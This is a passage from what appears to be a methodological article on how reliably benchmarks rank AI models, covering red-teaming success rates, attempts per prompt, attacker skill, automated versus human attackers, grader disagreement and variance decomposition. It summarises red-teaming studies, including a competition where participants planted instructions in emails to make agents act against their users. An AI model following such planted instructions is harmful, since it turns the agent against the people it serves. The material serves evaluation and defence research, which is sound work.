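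The 160 requests also may not all measure safety. Chu and colleagues meant each one to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. A model that answers harmless requests gets a worse safety score than one that refuses them, so the choice of requests can lower a model's rank for being helpful.

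### One attempt or fifty

Changing the number of attempts per prompt can reverse the ranking of two models, even when both face the same prompts, attackers and grader. Suppose each attempt against model A has a 5% chance of succeeding on every prompt. Each attempt against model B has a 24% chance of succeeding on a quarter of the prompts and no chance on the rest. The table shows the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeds.

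| Attempts per prompt | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 23.4% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 25.0% |

B looks slightly worse than A with one attempt per prompt, but A looks far worse with 50. Each attempt against A has a small chance of success on any prompt, so repeated attempts eventually succeed on almost all of them, whereas the attack success rate against B can never exceed 25%.

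Fifty attempts is the better test if attackers can automate repeated attempts, and one attempt is better if the provider bans an account after its first harmful request. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt as broken only if every attempt succeeds. With three attempts, that rule gives 0.01% for A and 0.35% for B, so B looks worse again.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a formula for how the rate grows. They assume that each prompt has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N:

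share of prompts broken ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

C and α depend on the distribution. A small α means many prompts have almost no chance of success, so extra attempts achieve little. Suppose attacks on two models both reach a 60% success rate after 100 attempts, one with an α of 0.5 and the other with 0.1. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate will be about 87% for the first and 68% for the second.

From 100 attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Their formula assumes that every prompt can eventually be broken, so it would mislead for a system like B. In their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. This result compares two attacks on one model, so it doesn't show that two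 models would switch ranks.

Allowing many attempts can also erase the differences between models' results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) took successful attacks from a public competition and ran them against 19 models in 44 scenarios. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate was close to 100% for most models, which made those models hard to rank.

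### Skilled and unskilled attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early large study, collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. About 15% of the workers made about 80% of the attacks. The researchers also estimated how effective each worker was and found that some were clearly better than others.

Differences in workers' skill and output didn't distort the comparison between models much. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, which spread strong and weak attackers across all the models, and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill.

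Organisers of public competitions have less control over who attacks which model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email, to try to make the agent act against its user. The organisers hid the models' names, but participants could choose their targets and switch between them. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

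A few skilled people strongly influenced these results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and each of the first four groups was written entirely by one person. Some models' rates might have been noticeably lower if one of those people had not entered. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not clearly have higher rates. The order of the models also stayed largely the same throughout the competition. Ranking the models separately for two random halves of the participants would show how much the order depends on who took part.

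Results also depend on when a model is added to a competition. The earlier competition's organisers warn that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model was added late, after participants had spent weeks practising on others.

Running the same attacks on every model removes some of these problems. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but it was no longer last. The attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 51% for Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B.

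When models are tested on a fixed set of attacks, the results depend on which model the attackers were trying to break when they wrote them. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A set built mostly from attacks on weak models would therefore make the strongest models look almost invulnerable and do little to distinguish between them.

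New models also have an advantage because nobody has yet written attacks against them. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, and 16% of the attacks in the same set worked on it. Attacks written against Gemini 2.5 Pro could explain part of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over it, but not most. The set included at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so no more than 369 were written against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on it again, about 36% of the remaining attacks would also have worked.

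### Prompts from several suppliers

Some safety benchmarks divide the writing among several organisations. For *AILuminate* (2025), the industry group MLCommons hired three suppliers to write prompts that test whether a model gives hazardous answers. Each wrote about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over 12 kinds of hazard and two kinds of user, one naive and one with some knowledge of AI safety. The official test has 12,000 prompts.

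This design suits a direct test of whether the author of the prompts affects the rankings. All three suppliers covered the same hazards in the same proportions, so if MLCommons ranked the models separately on each supplier's prompts, differences in subject matter would not explain a change in order. With about 4,000 prompts from each supplier, the measured rate for a model that gives hazardous answers 5% of the time would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, small enough to detect a modest advantage on one supplier's prompts.

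### People and automated attackers

Software can now produce attacks much faster than people can. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) compared automated and manual attacks on Crucible, a website where people try to break the defences of language models. Their data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges.

The researchers looked at whether each user eventually solved each challenge they tried. Users automated at least some of their attempts in 347 of about 6,600 cases and solved the challenge in 69.5% of those, compared with 47.6% of the manual cases. The rate was 76.9% for the 160 fully automated cases and 63.1% for the 187 that mixed automated and manual sessions.

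The choice of challenges doesn't explain the gap. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by how often people automated it gives about 48%, almost the same as the unweighted figure. But participants chose whether to automate. People who can write an attack script may be better attackers even without one, and those who write one have probably decided not to give up. Those who solved a challenge by hand in a few minutes had no reason to automate it.

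Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones, so some of their advantage could come from volume alone. This difference is partly due to how the researchers labelled the sessions. They counted any session with over 1,000 attempts as automated and most with ten or fewer as manual, and used a classifier and two language models for less obvious cases.

Mulla and colleagues compared attackers, and their results don't rank models. The challenges involved different tasks, and some switched models partway through the study.

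Apparently no one has published a study designed to test whether human and automated attacks produce the same model rankings. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why even their success rates are hard to compare. Entrants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average success rate understates what a skilled person can do. An automated attack may need far more attempts than a person and still be cheaper or faster.

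The closest evidence on human attackers comes from a peer review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026). The review gives attack success rates for three models that their developers had trained to resist attacks, each with a different defence.

| Defence | Human attackers | Automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

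Automated and human attackers rank the three models in the same order, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. The gaps between the models differ greatly depending on the attacker. RR and LAT look almost equally safe under automated attack, but human attackers broke LAT far more often than RR. A developer who relied on the automated results would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

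Different automated attacks can produce similar model rankings. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 small open models with six methods, one of which used templates that people had written earlier. They made 727 attempts for each of 300 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any attempt worked. They also sent each request once, undisguised. Across model families, the rankings from the two tests had a Kendall's tau of 0.83, meaning that about one pair of models in twelve was ordered differently.

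This is somewhat reassuring about the example of systems A and B, because few models changed places even though the two tests used very different numbers of attempts. The agreement may be weaker among leading models, because the models tested ranged from heavily defended ones to some that almost any attack could break. Both tests also used the same requests and graders, so any model that benefited from a grader's mistakes probably did so in both. None of the attackers was a person reacting to the model's answers.

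A proper test would give people and software the same models, goals and grader. It would assign people to models at random, as Ganguli and colleagues did, and limit both sides by time or money instead of number of attempts.

### Who judges the attack

The success rate depends on the grader even when the answers are identical. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The researchers then applied eight graders from these papers to the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama-2-7B and half from Llama-3-8B. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand.

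| Grader | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% |

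Four of the automated graders rate Llama-2 as more vulnerable, three rate Llama-3 as more vulnerable, and one rates them equal. Six of the eight score the models within a point of each other, so most of these differences in ranking reflect near ties. The HarmBench classifier and OpenAI Moderation give more sharply different results. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's harmful answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human grader had not counted as harmful, most of them refusals to help make weapons.

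All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. When attacks rarely succeed, the other 112 are enough to determine which model ranks as more vulnerable. Under a second attack that succeeded most of the time, seven of the eight graders rated Llama-3 more vulnerable, and the eighth scored the two models within half a point of each other. Only one person labeled the answers by hand, and only for the first attack, so those labels are a reference point rather than a definitive answer.

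Small changes in how the same grader is used also affect the results. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a grader's instructions without changing their meaning could move the share of answers rated harmful by more than 20 points. A shift of that size would not change the ranking if it were the same for every model.

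People also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected, their agreement with one another and with the original attackers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's conclusion about model size also depended on how success was measured. Larger models were no harder or easier to attack according to the attackers' own ratings, but an automated harmfulness score showed that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew.

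Chouldechova and colleagues show how a grader can create a difference between two equally safe systems. A grader's hit rate is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average:

reported rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose half of the attacks on each system succeed. On the first system's answers, the grader correctly identifies 76% of the successful attacks but also counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second system's answers, those figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both systems, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors created the 14-point gap.

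This may happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in which a rule-based grader put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT grader put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Either at least one grader made more mistakes on one model than on the other, or the two graders applied different standards of harm.

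If researchers check the grader against careful human labels for each system separately, they can correct for its errors by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives 50% for both systems. The correction works only if the labellers have first agreed on what counts as harm.

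## Measuring the reliability of a ranking

A reliable ranking stays the same when something unrelated to the models' ability changes. Testing specialists have a method for most of these changes, but no single method covers them all.

| Method | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs (test-retest) | The models' answers | Items and authors |
| Split halves | Which existing items count | Authors and test settings |
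| Parallel forms | All the items, and the authors if new people write them | The specification for the items |
| Inter-rater agreement | The grader | Items, authors and answers |
| Rank intervals | Whatever unit the researcher treats as a random draw | Everything else |
| Variance decomposition | Several sources at once | Anything the data do not vary |

Comparing rankings from parallel forms written by different people directly tests how the author affects the ranking. Rank intervals and variance decomposition can also test this, but only if the data include items by several authors and record who wrote each one.

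### Repeated runs

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, measured how much this affects rankings. They gave 20 models 120 questions from four mathematics contests and collected 80 answers from each model to each question. They compared the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs with the rankings from single runs.

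With the four contests pooled, the ranking from a single run had an average tau of 0.865 with the full ranking, so about 13 of the 190 pairs of models were in a different order. Each contest alone has only 30 questions, and the best of 69 ranking methods reached a tau between 0.78 and 0.86 on individual contests.

Two single runs would agree with each other less than either agrees with the 80-run average, because chance affects both. If scores follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.865 with the average implies a tau of about 0.81 between two single runs, which means 18 pairs of models would be ranked in a different order. A researcher who tests two authors' items with one run each can expect at least this much disagreement even if authorship has no effect.

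A ranking method can give stable results that are still wrong. Hariri and colleagues also tried Nanson's rule, a voting method that eliminates the weakest candidates round by round. On the pooled questions, it had the highest agreement of any method between its single-run rankings and its own 80-run ranking, with a tau of 0.892. But its single-run rankings had a tau of only 0.807 with the ranking by average accuracy.

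Reruns also need to produce new responses. When Anand asked language models to grade the same answers three times, the service used to access the models initially returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of the repeats. Anyone who missed this would have mistaken the copies for near-perfect consistency in the grading.

### Split halves

A split-half test randomly divides a benchmark's items into two groups and ranks the models on each. It detects changes in the ranking caused by which items are included. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, did this ten times for each of five benchmarks, using records for more than 3,000 models from a public leaderboard. They ranked the models first by accuracy and then by an ability estimate from item response theory. The table gives the average Spearman's rho between the two halves' rankings.

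| Benchmark | Accuracy | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.943 | 0.981 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| GSM8K | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| HellaSwag | 0.994 | 0.996 |

On WinoGrande, if scores follow a bell curve, the rise from 0.943 to 0.981 means that the share of model pairs the two halves order differently fell from about 10% to about 6%. Part of this gain may result from how ability is estimated. The estimates give more weight to items that agree with the rest of the benchmark, so if the calibration covered both halves, items in each half counted for more when they agreed with the other half.

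Each half has only half the items, so the full benchmark is more reliable than the correlation between halves suggests. The usual correction comes from a formula for the reliability of a test with K parts, where r is the average correlation between parts:

reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The correlation between the two halves of WinoGrande is 0.943, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.97 for the full benchmark. If each item counts as a separate part, the same formula closely approximates KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency for items marked right or wrong.

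*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how easy it is to misread KR-20. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts, so it gave no indication of Haiku's accuracy. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality.

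The measured reliability of a ranking depends on how much the models differ in ability. The models in Li and colleagues' study ranged from near-random guessers to capable systems. When Anand compared ten current leading models, differences between them made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four item sets.

Splitting the items into random halves, like resampling, cannot reveal the effect of a single author. If a benchmark records who wrote each item, researchers can instead split the items by author, with half of the authors in each group. If the rankings from these two groups agree less than rankings from random halves of the same size, authorship is probably affecting the ranking.

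### Parallel forms

Parallel forms are two versions of a test written to the same specification, with equal difficulty and an equal spread of scores. Exam boards use them so that candidates can sit different papers on different days. The closest example in AI evaluation is GSM1k, a rewritten version of GSM8K. The two tests' rankings of 28 models had a tau of 0.83.

Comparing rankings from two benchmarks on the same subject is a poor way to measure reliability. Li and colleagues compared model rankings on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, and found a Spearman's rho of 0.504 when models were ranked by accuracy and 0.738 when they were ranked by estimated ability. Between MMLU's college and high-school chemistry questions, rho was 0.439 for accuracy and 0.904 for estimated ability. The higher figure for ability suggests that most of the disagreement between the chemistry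 accuracy rankings came from uninformative items rather than from differences in the skills tested.

Desai and colleagues grouped their 56 benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and found that model rankings within a safety concept often correlated weakly. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format produced more similar rankings than benchmarks on the same subject. A low correlation between two bias tests could therefore come from differences in the definition of bias, the format or the scoring, as well as from who wrote the items.

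### Agreement between graders

Two graders can rank models in the same order while giving them different marks. Suppose they give three models these marks out of ten.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 6 |
| Model B | 6 | 4 |
| Model C | 4 | 2 |

The order is the same, but grader 2 is two points stricter. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure of agreement between graders, comes in one version that ignores strictness and one that counts it:

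agreement on order = V(model) / [V(model) + V(residual)]

agreement on level = V(model) / [V(model) + V(grader) + V(residual)]

V(model) is the variance between models, V(grader) is the variance in strictness, and V(residual) is everything else, including a grader's preference for a particular model. In this example they are 4, 2 and 0, so agreement is 1 on order and 0.67 on level. The measure of agreement on order also requires graders to agree on the size of the gaps between models, so it can fall below 1 even when they all rank the models in the same order. Averaging the scores of several graders divides V(grader) and V(residual) by the number of graders.

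A buyer who wants the best model needs graders to agree on how the models rank. If a developer will release a model only if it scores above 7, the graders need to agree on the scores themselves, because in this example model A passes with one grader and fails with the other.

The intraclass correlation does not show why graders disagree. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describe a statistical model that separates the causes:

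expected score = average + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect + item effect

The grader effect measures how strict a grader is, and the grader × model effect measures favouritism, such as a model's preference for its own answers. The researchers estimate both on an underlying scale, because marks from 1 to 10 may not be evenly spaced, and give each estimate an uncertainty range. They demonstrated the method on simulated data. Replacing graders with item authors would turn the grader × model term into an author × model interaction.

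Anand measured grader effects on real benchmarks, using 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each). The table gives the limit on reliability with a single grader, and the number of graders needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

| Item set | Limit, six current graders | Graders needed | Limit, all nine graders | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items screened for discrimination | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |
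| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |

The way graders score can matter more than how many there are. Anand switched MT-Bench from a general scale of 0 to 5 to its own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers. With the same systems, items and eight graders, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3.

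Asking graders which of two answers was better raised the limit to 0.986, although that test had only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators need to run every comparison in both orders.

### Drift in human judges

Chen and colleagues found that people's standards also change over time. They compared votes on 14 pairs of unchanged models that Chatbot Arena visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

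The change came both from existing voters becoming more critical and from new visitors arriving with higher standards. Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. The chance that a new visitor's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points with each month.

Over the first seven and a half months of 2024, voters judged the same pairs of models more harshly but still ranked them in much the same order. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the 95% confidence interval for the change in the stronger model's share of decisive votes was −1.9 to 1.9 points. The order was less steady in 2023, when there were far fewer votes and the stronger model's share dropped by as much as 9.4 points.

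Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An organisation that uses human graders over a long period could do the same by mixing in a fixed set of old answers.

### Rank intervals

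A rank interval is the range of places that a model could plausibly occupy. To find it, researchers compare the model with each of the others using significance tests, adjusted for the number of comparisons. If 3 of 15 models are significantly better than it and 9 are significantly worse, its rank interval runs from fourth to sixth.

The width of the interval depends on what researchers count as a separate observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, showed this with 15 models and 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with each question asked in 100 wordings. When they treated all 570,000 results for each model as separate observations, the models' intervals did not overlap. When they averaged the results within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the intervals did overlap, and three models could each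 have ranked fourth.

Models' relative strengths varied much more between subjects than between prompt wordings. The smaller number of observations does not explain the difference in interval width, because the intervals stayed narrow when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 prompt wordings as the observations.

Questions on one subject form a cluster because a model that is strong in that subject tends to do better on many of them. A hundred virology questions therefore provide less evidence about general ability than a hundred questions from different subjects. The same reasoning applies to items written by one person, although Neuhof and Benjamini did not group items by author. These items may share a style, favourite topics, typical traps, and misunderstandings that end up in the answer key, so a model that does well on one is more likely to do well on the next.

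In an invented example, five authors write 1,000 items each, and model A's lead over model B depends on who wrote them.

| Author | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 |

A leads by 3 points on average. If the models get different results on 20% of the items, treating all 5,000 items as independent observations gives a margin of error of 1.2 points, so A is clearly ahead. Treating the five authors as the observations gives a margin of 5.9 points, so either model could be better on items by a new author. With only one author there is a single observation, so no margin of error can be calculated.

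Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, extend the method to predict a model's rank on an untested task. They find the model's rank interval on each existing task, sort the lower and upper ends, and discard the most extreme ones. In simulations with tied models, their intervals for individual tasks contained the true ranks 98% of the time, compared with 66% for intervals from resampling.

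The same calculation could predict a model's rank on items by a new author, but it would need many authors. Guaranteeing 90% coverage requires at least 39 authors if half of the 10% allowed error is reserved for uncertainty about each author's own ranking. With five authors and the same reserve of 5 percentage points, the highest possible guarantee is about 62%. The calculation also assumes that the new author comes from the same pool as the others, so a study of items written by graduate students would not cover items written by a language model.

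### Separating several sources at once

Variance decomposition estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, then uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different evaluation design would be. In the largest application to AI agents, Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, supplied nearly all of the data, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 served as a check on the pooled results.

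The researchers calculated one reliability for complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, and another for the underlying models. When calculating reliability for the underlying models, they counted an advantage that appears only with one scaffold as error.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Complete systems | Underlying models | Underlying models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
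| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

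Reliability for complete systems ranges from 0.94 to 0.99, so a company choosing between finished products can mostly trust the rankings. Reliability for the underlying models is lower, from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited extra tasks would raise it by at most 0.10, because they would not average out the advantages from the scaffold. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks and would gain almost nothing from more.

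Hardy and colleagues also calculated how well two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, using a formula much like the intraclass correlation, but with scaffolds in place of graders. The result ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

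Using more benchmarks helped much more than using more tasks. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability of a ranking of underlying models rose from 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with all nine. The estimated variances show why. On the log-odds scale, they are about 0.61 for lasting differences between models, 0.27 for advantages on a particular benchmark, 0.13 for advantages with a particular scaffold, and 0.30 for advantages with a particular combination of the two. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks:

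one benchmark: 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.13 + 0.27 + 0.30) = 0.47

nine benchmarks: 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.13 + (0.27 + 0.30)/9) = 0.76

Using nine benchmarks shrinks the last two terms but not the 0.13 for the scaffold. With only one scaffold, even an unlimited number of benchmarks could not raise the result above about 0.82.

Pooling can also save money. The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. They checked this by drawing small samples of tasks 500 times. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the average tau with the full ranking was 0.80, and the same model came first 83% of the time.

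To see whether the pooled estimates carried over to other tests, the researchers compared them with rankings from four outside benchmarks. The pooled estimates had an average tau of 0.79 with those rankings, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of the nine scores. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four improvements was large enough to rule out chance.

All of these figures depend on which models are ranked, and they describe only the reliability of the models' order. The scores themselves were less reliable on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several, so a fixed pass mark would be much harder to justify than a ranking.

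Hardy and colleagues measured the effects of models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks, but not of item authors. Different teams built the benchmarks, so the 0.27 for benchmark-specific advantages probably includes some effect of authorship, mixed with the effects of subject, format and scoring. If authors who share a specification differed as much as whole benchmarks do, the reliability of a ranking based on one author's items would be at most 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27), or about 0.69, even ignoring scaffold effects. Such authors probably differ less, but nobody has measured by how much.

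### A study that would measure author effects

To measure author effects, researchers would need to have several authors write items to the same specification, then test every model on every item. The specification would fix the topic, format, length and number of items at each level of difficulty. Without it, one author might write mostly algebra items and another mostly geometry items, and the study would measure the difference between topics instead of between authors.

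Suppose ten authors each write two batches of 50 items, and 20 models answer all 1,000 items three times. That makes 60,000 answers, which is affordable for short questions. The authors could include experts, crowdworkers and language models, with several of each so that the researchers can distinguish differences between groups from differences between individual authors. If a language model both writes items and is ranked, the researchers should report its results on its own items separately.

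The item writers would work independently and keep their items private until testing ends. Reviewers who do not know who wrote each item would check the wording and the answer key. The researchers would measure difficulty using a group of models outside the ranking, match the writers' items by difficulty, and then measure it again using a second such group. The second measurement is meant to avoid the matching error that affected the rebuilt ImageNet. The researchers should not use any of the ranked models to select items.

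The three runs would use the same settings, and the models would generate new answers each time. Software would mark items whose answers have a single correct form. Graders would mark the rest without seeing the name of the model or the item's author, and each grader would mark answers from every combination of model and author. A fixed set of old answers would be mixed in throughout to check whether the graders' standards drifted.

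The number of items limits what such a study could detect. If two models get different results on 20% of items, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points across sets of 100 items, even if authorship has no effect. An author effect of 3 points would raise that to 5.4, an increase too small to detect for a single pair of models. Twenty models and ten authors give 171 independent comparisons, which should be enough to show that the effect exists, but not which author's items favour which model. Related models often fail the same items, so the effective number of comparisons would be somewhat lower.

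The researchers would calculate tau between each author's two batches and between batches by different authors, with equal numbers of items and matched difficulty. If tau were 0.80 within authors and 0.78 between them, a new author would change the ranking little more than new items from the same author would. If tau were 0.80 within authors and 0.60 between them, a benchmark by one author would not reliably predict how the models rank on anyone else's items, however many questions it had.
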